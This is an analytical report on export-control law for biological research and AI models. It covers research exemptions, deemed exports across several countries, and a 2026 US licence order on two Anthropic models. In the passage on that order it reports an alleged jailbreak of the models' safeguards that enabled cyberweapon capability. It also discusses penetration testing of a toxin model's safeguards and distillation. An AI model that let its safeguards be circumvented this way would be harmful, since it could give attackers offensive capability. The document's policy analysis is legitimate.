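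"Principally" and "primarily" allow for mixed motives. A biologist who mainly wants to know how a toxin enters a nerve cell doesn't lose the exemption by hoping that the answer will lead to an antidote. "Specific" makes the exemption broader still, because a general hope of benefiting medicine, which nearly all grant applicants express, is not a specific aim. But a project to make one vaccine survive without refrigeration has a specific aim, even if the team also learns a lot about proteins.

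Both tests concern the purpose of the work, not who does it, how dangerous the findings are or whether anyone will publish them. As written, the exemption covers a company that studies a listed toxin only to understand it and keeps the findings secret, just as it would cover a university doing the same work.

The exemption does not cover software, but this rarely matters because few programs are on the lists. It would affect a university team that writes design software for a listed DNA synthesizer as part of a basic research project. The team would need a licence to send the program to a colleague in Brazil, unless it first put the program in the public domain.

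The Group does not specify whether the exemption covers only the results of research or also its inputs. If a manufacturer sends unpublished fermenter drawings to a Brazilian university for a basic research project, the project may qualify, but the drawings themselves are hard to describe as research.

### The Dutch licence for a bird flu paper

A Dutch court has applied this definition to a paper on bird flu. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Ferrets catch influenza much as people do, so the result suggested that H5N1 might cause a human pandemic. The US National Institutes of Health had funded the work, and the team wanted to publish it in the American journal *Science*.

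In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the paper be published only with certain details removed. The board changed its mind in March 2012 after seeing a revised manuscript, although a third of its members still opposed publication, according to *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* (Enemark, 2017).

The American debate took the Dutch government by surprise. Van der Bruggen (2015), in *Gain-of-Function Debate*, recounts that officials saw an export licence as the only instrument available to them. Ministers explained their position in a letter to parliament on 19 April 2012, *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (Dutch government, 2012). European law required a licence to export the virus, and they held that the same duty applied to detailed information about developing or producing it. The manuscript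 contained such information, so Fouchier needed a licence before he could submit it to *Science*. The letter did not mention the exemption for basic research. Enemark describes the demand for a licence as the first of its kind in Europe.

Fouchier at first intended to publish without a licence. A ministry spokeswoman warned that he could face up to six years in prison, according to CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. The government then held a closed meeting in The Hague with scientists and security experts. Fouchier applied for a licence under protest after the meeting. The Dutch government told parliament on 27 April that it had granted the licence, and *Science* published the paper in June.

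### What the courts decided

The Erasmus Medical Center had its licence but objected to having needed one. After the government rejected its objection in December 2012, the center went to court. It argued that the study was basic research because the team wanted to understand how influenza becomes transmissible between mammals. It also argued that the methods were in the public domain because other scientists had already described them.

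The District Court of Noord-Holland rejected both arguments on 20 September 2013. The court read the European regulation's exemptions narrowly because the regulation was meant to prevent proliferation. It rejected the public domain argument because the team's own decisions had produced new results, even though the methods were already in the literature, according to a letter from the European Society for Virology to the European Commission (2013). Enemark adds that the court took *Science*'s willingness to publish the paper as a sign that the findings were new.

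On basic research, the court ruled that making H5N1 airborne was "a practical goal", according to CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* (2013). It also ruled that scientists may not decide for themselves whether their work is basic. In its view, letting them do so would undermine states' duty under Resolution 1540 to prevent the spread of biological weapons.

The court's reasoning about the public domain is sound, since using a known method does not put a new result in the public domain. Its reasoning about the practical goal is weaker, because the court treated the product of an experiment as the aim of the research. A geneticist who disables a gene in a mouse to find out what the gene does also produces an altered mouse on purpose, but few people would call that applied research. If producing an altered organism were enough to rule out basic research, much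 of experimental biology would not qualify.

The court might have reached the same result more convincingly by considering the practical aims that Fouchier and his defenders gave for the work. Arms Control Law, a blog on weapons treaties, published an interview with van der Bruggen, a Dutch political scientist who has worked on biosecurity for the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences. In the interview, *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), he recalls that Fouchier sometimes called the work fundamental and at other times said he was looking for vaccines or ways to prevent bird flu. The European Society for Virology supported the claim that the study was basic, but its letter also said that scientists conduct such studies principally to guide prevention and treatment. If so, the studies have a practical aim, and perhaps a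 specific one.

In the summer of 2015 (accounts of the case give dates from 18 June to 15 July), the appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the district court's judgment on procedural grounds. Fouchier had applied for and received a licence, so the medical center had suffered no damage and had no legal interest left to pursue. The appeal court therefore did not decide whether the research was basic or whether the government had been entitled to demand a licence.

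The Dutch government believed that the proceedings had vindicated its approach, but its opponents could point out that the only judgment in the government's favour no longer stood. Van der Bruggen, who had read both rulings, said that scientists generally assumed they still needed a licence, and that anyone who wanted a ruling on the exemption should go to court before applying for a licence. Enemark concluded that the law remained unclear. The European Union replaced the regulation in 2021 but kept its definition of basic scientific research.

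### The line between basic and applied biology

Virologists worried mainly that the district court's reasoning might apply to other papers besides Fouchier's. The European Society for Virology counted around 90 viruses and micro-organisms on the European list and cited an estimate that Dutch scientists alone published about 100 papers a year on them. Even an easy licence application reportedly took about eight weeks in the Netherlands. The society feared delays in sharing findings during outbreaks and thought the officials screening the manuscripts might know little about scientific publishing.

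Those figures probably overstate the burden. A paper that describes a disease's symptoms or compares treatments contains little or nothing needed to develop or produce the pathogen, so it is not controlled technology and doesn't need an exemption. Research on agents that are not on the list doesn't need one either. Fouchier expected the ruling to have no effect on his planned work on H7N9, another bird flu virus, because he understood that the European list did not include it.

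A deeper objection is that biology doesn't divide neatly into basic and applied research. Van der Bruggen said he sometimes wondered whether fundamental research still existed in the life sciences, since researchers now think about applications from the start. Enemark says that basic questions inspire new technologies, which then open up new basic questions. He also points out that a scientist can call the same project applied to win public money and basic to avoid export controls.

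This supports the district court's refusal to let researchers classify their own work, but it doesn't mean officials are any better at classifying it. The dispute led the government to ask the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences (KNAW) for advice, which KNAW gave in *Improving biosecurity* (2013). Van der Bruggen reports that the academy wanted a small permanent board to help scientists judge the security and political aspects of their work, from the funding stage onwards. The government declined in October 2014 because it thought its export control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise. The academy regretted this because neither office is independent of the government.

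Purpose may also be the wrong test. Van der Bruggen observed that the H5N1 research posed no problem in a secure laboratory in Rotterdam but would have been extremely problematic in Damascus in 2015. The Group's definition does not depend on such circumstances, so the same project would be equally basic in both cities.

Enemark would change what happens after officials decide that research is not exempt. He argues that under the European rules, the Dutch government could only allow full publication or forbid it. He proposes a licence for "targeted export", which would let researchers send their full findings to a list of named people who need them for public health. Fouchier had estimated that he could share the results with over 100 organisations and perhaps 1,000 experts. Enemark admits that some recipients might pass the findings on. The scientists would also lose the career benefit of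 a paper in a leading journal.

### American and Australian tests based on publication

In American law, the purpose of the research hardly matters. Section 734.8 of the Export Administration Regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security administers, exempts technology and software that arise from "fundamental research" and that the researchers intend to publish. Fundamental research is work in science, engineering or mathematics, however practical, whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. A sponsor may check a draft to protect patent rights or to remove confidential information that it supplied, but the exemption doesn't apply if the sponsor has a general right to stop publication.

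The American rule is also clearer about technology supplied to researchers for their work. It does not exempt such technology if it is controlled, so a manufacturer would normally still need a licence to send confidential fermenter drawings to a Brazilian university.

Fouchier's project would probably have passed the American test, because his team meant to publish everything. Part of it might have failed if the team had accepted the advisory board's first recommendation and withheld the details. *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits of the Synthesis*, an article on the making of horsepox virus, explains that in the United States, research information that scientists don't share openly can become subject to export control, and they may then need a licence even to discuss it with people abroad. It argues that in the H5N1 case this would have kept the findings from foreign public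 health partners.

Australia used the Group's definition almost word for word until 1 September 2024. *Export Control Changes* (2024), a guide by the Australian regulator, Defence Export Controls, explains the new exception for "fundamental research", which officials worked out with universities and other research bodies. The exception covers both basic and applied research, provided that the researchers intend to make the results public or the results are of a kind that people would ordinarily publish or share broadly. There must also be no restrictions on disclosure for purposes connected with the security or defence of Australia or any other country.

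The change widened the exception just as Australia was extending its controls to some transfers to foreign nationals inside the country. In one of the regulator's examples, university research on new composite materials qualifies even if the materials might be useful for armour and a government agency funds the work, provided that nobody restricts publication. In another, a university's radar project with a defence contractor does not qualify if the contractor must approve any release of the results. The regulator also recognises a grey area as work moves from general principles towards a product, for instance from the aerodynamics of very fast flight to the development of a hypersonic vehicle.

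Suppose a university team is looking for a more reliable way to grow a listed bacterium so that a manufacturer can make larger batches of a vaccine. The team will publish all its results, and nobody has the right to stop it from doing so. The project fails the Group's test because it has a specific practical aim, but it passes the American and Australian tests. Now suppose the team has no product in mind and studies only how the bacterium senses temperature, but a drug company pays for the work and keeps the findings secret. That project could pass the Group's test but would fail the American and Australian tests.

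The publication tests are easier to apply, because officials can check the terms of a contract more easily than a scientist's motives. But they exempt even a dangerous finding if the researchers plan to publish it. The Group's test lets a government examine some research before its release, as the Dutch government did, but gives officials no reason to examine dangerous research that is truly basic.

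### Three AI projects under the tests

Suppose a British university laboratory trains a general model on millions of protein sequences to learn which patterns evolution has preserved. It can make a good case that this is basic research, especially if it studies the trained model to find out what those patterns mean. The case is harder if it only wants accurate predictions, because a model can predict well without anyone learning a principle from it. If the laboratory is building a design tool for drug companies, it has a practical aim, but perhaps not a specific one, since the tool could help to design almost any protein. A court that followed the Dutch district court might treat a working tool as a practical goal in itself. The laboratory would rarely need the exemption, however, because the weights of such a general model are usually not controlled technology.

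The exemption matters much more if the laboratory then fine-tunes the model to improve a named property of a listed agent, such as the stability of one toxin. The fine-tuned weights may well be controlled, and the work probably fails the Group's second test because its aim is very specific and closely resembles the goal that the Dutch court called practical.

The laboratory could reply that it wants to understand why some proteins are more stable than others and chose this toxin as an example. That would be more believable if it had trained the model to predict both increases and decreases in stability and had picked the variants for what they would reveal about it. But the two projects could produce nearly identical weights. An official who applied the purpose test could exempt one file and require a licence for the other, even though a recipient in Brazil could do the same things with both.

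An American laboratory could avoid this argument by planning to publish the weights. Its project would then be fundamental research even if the only aim was a more stable toxin. The same would be true in Australia, where the regulator sets no limit on how long researchers may take to publish. A laboratory there could hold the weights back for two years, send them to foreign colleagues in the meantime and remain within the exception, as long as it intended to publish and nobody restricted it from doing so. Even after two years, it would be hard to prove that the laboratory did not intend to publish.

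The last case is a company that posts a research preprint about a toxin model but withholds the weights. The preprint is public, so anyone can send it abroad. In the United States, the exemption covers only the technology or software that the researchers intend to publish, so it doesn't extend to the weights. Once the company decides to keep the weights proprietary, they are subject to the export regulations, and the company would need a licence to send them to Brazil if they fell under a controlled entry.

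Australia's wording gives the company a better argument. The exception covers technology "produced in the course of" fundamental research, so the company could argue that it covers the weights even if only the findings in the preprint count as the results. The regulator would probably disagree, since it says commercially sensitive, proprietary research does not qualify. If officials accepted the argument, a company could exempt any secret model by publishing a short paper about it.

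Under the Group's definition, withholding a model's weights does not affect whether they are exempt. If a company trained a model to learn how a toxin works, with no product in view, the weights could be exempt even if nobody outside the company had seen them. The company would find it hard to prove that it had no product in view if it sold access to the model or had described it to investors as a future product. A university that did the same work and kept the weights private for safety reasons would find this much easier to prove.

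## Deemed exports to foreign nationals inside a country

The Australia Group defines an export as an "actual shipment or transmission" of listed items "out of the country", so showing unpublished technology to a foreign colleague in the next office is not an export. Some participants have added stricter rules. The United States, Australia and Japan can require a licence when a company reveals controlled technology to certain people inside the country, as if it had sent the technology abroad. American law calls this a deemed export. The UK and the European Union have no general rule of this kind.

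### Why controls on spoken help leave a gap

The Group's controls on spoken technical assistance apply only if the assistance leaves the country. They can cover a telephone call in which an engineer in Boston explains to a customer in Brazil how to build a 50-litre fermenter, but they do not cover the same explanation given in person to a Brazilian customer visiting Boston.

The customer then takes the knowledge home, but carrying it in memory is hard to call a shipment or a transmission. When the customer repeats the explanation to colleagues in São Paulo, everyone involved is outside the United States, and Brazil does not belong to the Group.

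The Group's Guidelines limit licensing to destinations beyond a government's jurisdiction or control, and a visitor at the meeting in Boston is within American jurisdiction. This makes it difficult to argue that the meeting is the first stage of an export, even though everyone knows the visitor will go home. The gap in coverage is smaller for files, because a visitor who takes fermenter drawings or model weights home on a laptop has exported them in the ordinary sense.

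### The American rule on release

BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines export to include "releasing or otherwise transferring" technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. Source code is the form of a program that programmers write and read. The rule leaves out object code, the form that a computer runs, presumably because people learn little from looking at it.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 734.15 Release* (2016), a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals the technology, or when people exchange the technology in speech or writing. A tour of a fermenter factory could therefore count as a release if a foreign visitor could see how the company makes the seals, but seeing only the outside of a steel tank would not.

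BIS treats the release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. In BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, an Indian who later becomes a British citizen counts as British, even if they keep their Indian citizenship. The rule applies to foreign nationals, including tourists, students and researchers, except US permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum.

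A company needs a licence to share controlled technology with a foreign national if it would need one to send the technology to that person's country. For most listed toxins, it therefore needs no licence to share the technology with citizens of Australia Group countries. However, BIS's *§ 742.2 Proliferation of chemical and biological weapons* requires a licence to send technology for producing ricin or saxitoxin to any destination, including Australia, Canada and the UK. BIS can also apply controls to foreign staff under other powers, and the Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic covered the company's foreign employees.

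### Australia's offence and its exempt countries

Australia introduced a similar control on 1 September 2024, and criminal penalties have applied since 1 March 2025. Under section 10A of the Defence Trade Controls Act, anyone who supplies listed technology to a foreign person inside Australia without a permit can face ten years in prison. Under the Act, "supply" includes providing access, and a company supplies technology when it gives it to its own employee. Australian citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign.

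The Act exempts citizens and permanent residents of countries on a Foreign Country List. The list, as reproduced by Defence Export Controls, has 31 countries, including India, Japan, the United States, the UK and most EU states. Romania and Croatia are not on it, although both belong to the Australia Group. A Romanian researcher in Sydney could therefore need a permit to see technology for a listed toxin that they could see in Boston without a licence.

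Australia and the United States also treat dual citizens differently. A researcher with Brazilian and Portuguese citizenship appears to qualify for the Australian exemption regardless of which citizenship came first, because Portugal is on the list. American officials would treat the same researcher as Brazilian if the Brazilian citizenship were more recent.

Australia singles out the same two toxins as the United States, ricin and saxitoxin. The Australian Government's *Defence Trade Controls (Excluded DSGL goods and DSGL technology) Determination 2024* (2024) removes the country exemption for technology to develop or produce them. A laboratory in Sydney therefore needs a permit to share this technology even with a British or American employee. The laboratory also cannot rely on the Act's separate exceptions for government staff and people with security clearances.

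### Japan's test of foreign influence

Japanese law considers where people live and whom they answer to. A company in Japan needs a licence to transfer controlled technology to a "non-resident", even if both are in Tokyo. *Security Export Control Guidance* (2025), from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), counts foreigners as residents if they work at an office in Japan or have stayed for at least six months. Most foreign employees therefore become residents as soon as they start work. Before 2022, an employer could share controlled technology with them without a licence.

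A clarification that took effect on 1 May 2022 extended Japan's rules to three categories of residents under strong foreign influence. The first covers people who work under the direction of a foreign company, university or government, such as a professor in Kyoto with a second post abroad. The second covers people who get at least a quarter of their annual income from a foreign government, which can include students on state scholarships. The third covers people who act in Japan on a foreign government's instructions.

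The first category does not cover the professor if the parties have agreed that the Japanese university's instructions take priority over the foreign university's. It also excludes people who work for both a Japanese company and a foreign company in the same group, if one company holds at least half of the voting rights in the other.

These categories apply to Japanese citizens as well as foreigners. Employers usually check by asking new staff to sign a declaration and to report any later change. In guidance for universities, METI says that someone falls into the third category only if they have received an actual instruction or request, so a general legal duty to help a foreign state's intelligence work is not enough.

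### Destination in the UK and the EU

Defence Export Controls says the Australian offence brings the country into line with the United States and the UK. The comparison with the UK is doubtful. According to the UK government's March 2021 guidance, *Exporting military or dual-use technology*, British controls do not depend on nationality, except for some activities of British people overseas. A transfer within the UK needs no licence unless the technology is for weapons of mass destruction outside the country.

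The UK government instead applies its controls based on where the recipient is. If an employee opens a controlled file on the company network during a trip abroad, that is an export to that country, even if the employee is British and shows the file to nobody. A foreign visitor who downloads controlled technology in London needs a licence before taking it home on a laptop.

British guidance covers less spoken help than the Group's text does. It applies the ordinary controls to a telephone or video call when someone reads out controlled technology from a document, or describes it closely enough to have much the same effect. An expert who explains something never written down may therefore need no licence, unless the help is for weapons of mass destruction.

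The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation also treats a transfer of technology as an export only if the destination is outside the EU's customs territory. Its nearest equivalent to a deemed export is a rule on technical assistance to residents of non-EU countries who are temporarily in the EU. The provider needs an authorisation if officials have told it that the listed items concerned may be for a weapons programme or certain military uses. If the provider already knows this, it must notify the authorities, who decide whether it needs an authorisation. A foreign researcher who has settled in Paris for work would not normally count as being in the EU temporarily.

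### A researcher with access to a toxin model

Suppose a Brazilian researcher joins an AI laboratory that has fine-tuned a protein model on unpublished technology for producing a listed toxin. Assume that the model's weights, which the laboratory has not released, are controlled technology and that no research exemption applies.

On Monday an administrator gives the researcher permission to open the folder containing the weights. On Tuesday the researcher opens the weights file and sees numbers. On Wednesday the researcher copies the file to another computer, and on Thursday runs the model and reads production details in its answers.

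If a laboratory in Boston gives a foreign researcher permission to access controlled technology, the permission alone is probably not a release, because nobody has yet inspected or exchanged any technology. But the American rule also covers acts that cause a release through "access information", such as a password, so the laboratory would need a licence by the time the researcher used the password to obtain the technology.

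It is unclear whether opening the file on Tuesday counts, because a person can't learn anything by reading the numbers. Copying the file probably counts, because "otherwise transferring" technology does not require anyone to understand it. Thursday is the clearest case, because the researcher has read the production details. In practice, the laboratory should apply for a licence before Monday, because it can't easily control what the researcher does with the folder afterwards.

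If officials classified the weights as object code, copying them would not be a deemed export, but the production details in the model's answers could still be controlled technology.

The Boston laboratory needs a licence for this researcher whichever listed toxin is involved, because Brazil is not in the Australia Group. If the researcher had since become a Portuguese citizen, the laboratory would need a licence only for ricin or saxitoxin. It would need no licence if the researcher had an American green card.

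If the laboratory is in Sydney, it needs a permit before the administrator grants access on Monday. Providing access counts as a supply, and Defence Export Controls cites access to secure folders as an example. The laboratory needs the permit even if the researcher never opens the folder.

If the laboratory is in Tokyo and employs the researcher there, it ordinarily needs no licence on any of the four days. It would need one if Brazil's government paid a quarter of the researcher's income. It would also need one for a Japanese colleague with a second job at a Brazilian university, unless an exception applied. METI's guidance on cloud storage suggests that the laboratory should apply before giving access, because a company needs a licence to put controlled technology on a server that non-residents can reach.

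A London laboratory needs no licence for any of these events unless the technology is for a weapons programme abroad. If the researcher flies to São Paulo with the weights on a laptop, or opens the folder from a hotel there, that is an export and needs a licence. The same is true for a British colleague. The same rules would normally apply to a laboratory in Paris.

### Whether the controls are worth their cost

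The main argument for deemed-export controls is that people take knowledge with them when they leave. METI warns universities that technology is hard to recover once someone has transferred it. Before the 2022 change, if one resident of Japan gave technology to another who then passed it to a foreign organisation, only the second transfer needed a licence. The person making that transfer might be working for the foreign organisation and so have a reason not to apply. The new rule requires the original holder to apply for a licence before the first transfer.

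This argument fits know-how better than weights. A researcher can remember an unpublished production step or fine-tuning method, but not billions of numbers. Weights have to be taken out as a file, and carrying a controlled file abroad already needs a licence in all these countries. Deemed-export controls can still help protect weights by limiting how many people can copy them, though a laboratory could get much of that benefit by restricting downloads for all its staff.

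Critics object that the American and Australian controls discriminate by nationality, which is a poor guide to whether someone will pass on secrets. A Brazilian who has worked in Boston for ten years on temporary visas needs a licence, while an American citizen secretly paid by a foreign government does not. Defenders can reply that officials refuse few licences and that nationality is easy to check. But an employer may keep foreign staff off a project to avoid the paperwork.

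Japan's test avoids part of this objection. METI's *Request for Your Cooperation for Compliance with the Regulations of Deemed Export* (2021) tells new university staff that everyone, including Japanese citizens, has to make the declaration. It says that the check is "not intended to discriminate" and that people in the three categories are not necessarily a security concern. Foreign students are still more likely than Japanese students to have a scholarship from a foreign government. The test also depends heavily on honest answers, which a spy would not give. An employer that follows METI's guidelines is not at fault if it fails to discover that an employee is in one of the categories.

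International teams bear much of the burden. Australia offers no bulk permits for these transfers, so a laboratory with ten non-exempt foreign researchers needs ten permits. Someone who presents controlled technology at an invitation-only conference in Australia likewise needs a permit for every non-exempt foreigner in the audience. Japan's METI aims to decide applications within 90 days, and warns new staff that they may have to wait for access or never get it. A 90-day wait could keep a researcher out of much of the work on a new model.

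There is little public evidence that controls on access inside a country prevent weapons programmes from obtaining technology. METI's guidance for universities describes six cases in which Japanese institutions broke export rules. In one, a licence for joint research with an overseas institution had expired. In another, a camera was declared at far below its value. In a third, a research institute's outdated classification system failed to identify a microorganism as newly listed. All six cases involved exports abroad, and METI attributes them to mistakes. The most serious example in the guidance is a company that shipped measuring machines with falsified performance data, one of which was found in a Libyan nuclear facility.

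These cases suggest that a government with limited staff might prevent more harm by checking shipments and overseas transfers than by reviewing every foreign member of a laboratory. Deemed-export controls may still have prevented harm that these cases don't show, because refusing a licence or keeping a file from a researcher leaves little public trace.

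## Remote access to hosted models and the export status of their outputs

When a customer in Brazil queries a hosted model, the weights stay on the provider's server and the customer receives only the output. The provider may have exported the model, if letting someone use it from abroad counts as exporting it, or the output, if the text or sequence returned is controlled technology.

A model's weights and its outputs can differ in export status. A general language model's weights are usually not controlled, but the model could still produce a controlled paragraph. A toxin model's weights may be controlled even though most of its answers to a hospital concern treatments, which are not controlled.

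Under the Australia Group's text, querying a hosted model from abroad fairly clearly does not export the model, because no part of it leaves the country. The model's answer does leave the country, however, and the Group counts sending technology electronically as an export.

### Remote access in American and British guidance

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) long took a similar view of software in general. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, as the basis for BIS's consistent position that remote access to cloud software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Companies have relied widely on these opinions, which were still on the BIS website in June 2026. On this view, a foreign firm that uses an American accounting program through a web browser is using the program without receiving a copy of it.

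A hosted AI model fits that description, since the user sends a request and receives a result. But the condition about transferring technology matters more for an AI model than for an accounting program, because the model's answers could include instructions for growing a bacterium. A provider that relies on the American position for access to its model would still have to consider what the answers contain.

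Under UK government guidance on cloud services, whether stored files containing controlled technology need an export licence depends on where the people who access them are, regardless of where the server is or whether the files are encrypted. A London company can keep fermenter drawings on a server in Ireland for its British staff without a licence, but it needs one before an engineer in São Paulo opens them.

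Suppose the British company from the earlier examples keeps its toxin model on a server and gives a Brazilian hospital an account. The company needs a licence if the hospital can download the weights. If the hospital can only send questions, it does not access the weights file in any ordinary sense. The guidance on maintenance work supports this reading, because it treats a foreign technician's access as a transfer when the technician can review the technology, and a person who queries a model can't review its weights.

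The same guidance requires a licence before a penetration test (a simulated attack on a computer system) if an overseas tester is likely to access and review controlled technology. A company that hires a Brazilian firm to attack the toxin model's safeguards might therefore need a licence, because a successful attack would show the testers the production details that the safeguards were meant to hold back.

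### The order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government departed from its earlier position. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June. The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, was an is-informed letter, a notice to a named company that a specified export needs a licence. It took effect immediately and required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting, re-exporting or transferring Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

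Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for every customer worldwide. Its other models stayed available.

The letter's first legal ground was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. Its second was section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which lets BIS require a licence when it finds an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user, or serve a military-intelligence purpose, in certain countries, including China and Russia.

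Neither ground concerns chemical or biological weapons, and the government did not invoke any Australia Group control. The public argument was about cyberattacks. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak" for Fable 5, a way of getting round the model's safeguards. It said the demonstration it reviewed had identified a few minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find.

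The government's supporters described a much more serious problem. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak that made a cyber weapon operable. Sacks also said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A single-source report said officials feared that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Anthropic says the government never raised this with the company, according to Tech Policy Press.

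On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the partners were American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter left the requirement for Fable 5 in place. The same day, another AI developer announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials.

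The Commerce Department withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. According to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026), the department based its decision on Anthropic's commitments to look for security risks and report them, to work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and to disclose malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos. The department reserved the right to bring back the requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Lutnick wrote on X that the two weeks of talks had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

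Legion LegalTech, an American company that builds litigation software with Anthropic's models and has employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. The Next Web (2026) reports that the company asked the judge to vacate the order and planned to seek an injunction against enforcement. Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), and argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act. The government withdrew the order a week later, which may have made the case moot. No court appears to have ruled on whether the order was lawful.

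### Whether access to the models was an export

The Commerce Department has fairly regularly sent is-informed letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented, because it cut off every foreign national from products that had needed no licence the day before.

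The most important legal objection is that the government's power to license exports covers access to a hosted model only if that access is an export. For a foreign national inside the United States, that requires a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who uses Fable never sees its weights, architecture or source code. When BIS wrote its current definition of "release" in 2016, it explained that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release and that potential access to technology is not a release.

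The government could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means sending it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories do this. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing distillation to reverse engineering object code. Engineers can sometimes recover source code this way, with difficulty, yet BIS does not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

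That comparison applies only to people inside the country, because sending object code abroad can be an ordinary export. But someone abroad who uses a hosted model doesn't receive object code either. Distillation also trains a new model on the hosted model's answers rather than copying the original weights. If the harm comes from the answers, the government would have to show that the answers are controlled technology, and the letter contains no argument that they are.

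Fable is hard to describe as published, because Anthropic had not published the weights or allowed anyone to pass them on, although hundreds of millions of people could use the model. The objection that the regulations exempt widely available software is therefore a weaker one.

The choice of legal grounds also drew criticism. The military-intelligence provision concerns particular countries, but the letter applied worldwide, covering a Canadian software tester as well as a Russian officer. Mayer Brown thinks the government had some factual basis to see a risk of diversion, given the models' reported offensive abilities, but knows of no precedent for using this provision to impose a worldwide licence requirement. Sanctions law might have been an alternative, since the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. Harvard Law Review considers that route even weaker legally,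 partly because the underlying statute protects the exchange of "informational materials".

Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and calls the legal framework at least plausible on its face. He distinguishes between controls on the weights, on dangerous answers and on any use of the model. The weights fit export law best, but a control on them would affect only the foreign employees who have access to them. A ban on all foreign use would need the further justification that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop the dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed.

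The order was therefore easiest to justify for foreign employees who handled the weights directly and hardest to justify for ordinary users abroad, who made up most of the people affected. Those employees were also among the first people the government exempted, at least for Mythos 5.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the decision before a House of Representatives committee in July. He said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive (S&P Global, 2026). He said a centre for AI standards elsewhere in the Commerce Department makes such assessments. He confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications, had not formally reviewed the letter, but said the law did not require them to.

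Several members of the committee objected to the method more than the outcome. Gregory Meeks, its senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Kessler pointed to a June executive order that lets developers voluntarily give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release. He added that companies now know BIS can limit the spread of their models if they don't take part.

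Kessler's defence covers the danger of the models and the procedure for sending letters, but does not explain why answering a foreigner's question exports the model. BIS would face the same difficulty if it sent a similar letter about a hosted toxin model, even though that model's weights might well be on the control list.

### The Remote Access Security Act and the rule on computing chips

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would settle part of the argument by amending the Export Control Reform Act so that BIS could regulate remote access to items under its authority. The House passed the bill in January 2026, according to Rozenshtein. Mayer Brown described it as still pending on 30 June, and its later progress is unclear.

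Critics of the June order cite the bill as evidence that BIS lacks this power today, since Congress would not need to grant a power that BIS already had. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt, and only one chamber had voted on the bill. If the bill became law, BIS could require a licence before a Brazilian laboratory queried a controlled toxin model in Boston. BIS would still have to make a separate rule to turn a general language model into a listed item.

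In November 2026 BIS issued a rule about remote access, but to computing chips rather than hosted models. According to BIS (2026), its purpose is to stop people from getting around limits on chip exports by renting the same chips in a third country. A Chinese company that can't import advanced American chips might otherwise use them remotely in a data centre in, say, Malaysia.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a company has needed a licence since 19 November to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips anywhere if it knows that they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to certain customers. These customers are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing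 performance, BIS's measure of combined chip power, at one data centre or across several linked ones.

The requirement also applies if a data centre that already has the chips later starts serving such customers above the threshold. Data centres that did so before the rule came out have 90 days to get a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". The public can comment until 19 January 2027. The same rule formally removed the entry for model weights that BIS had created in January 2025.

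Renting chips and querying a model are both forms of remote access, but they give the customer different things. Someone who rents chips gets computing power, which they could use to train a model or forecast the weather, but they have to supply the program, data and expertise. Someone who queries a model benefits from training that another company has already done, and can do so from a cheap laptop. The model's host can read the customer's questions and the answers, whereas a chip owner usually doesn't know what the customer is calculating.

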